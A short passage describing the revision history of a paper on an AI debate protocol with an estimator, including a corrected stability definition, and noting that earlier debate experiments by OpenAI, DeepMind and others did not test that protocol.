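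The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains their corrected definition. The paper presents mathematical results and recommendations for experiments. The debate experiments it cites include OpenAI's physics debates and the 2023 and 2024 studies by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues, none of which used an estimator. DeepMind's August 2026 training experiment did not test the protocol either, because its critic wrote objections to a complete solution and put no probabilities on subclaims.
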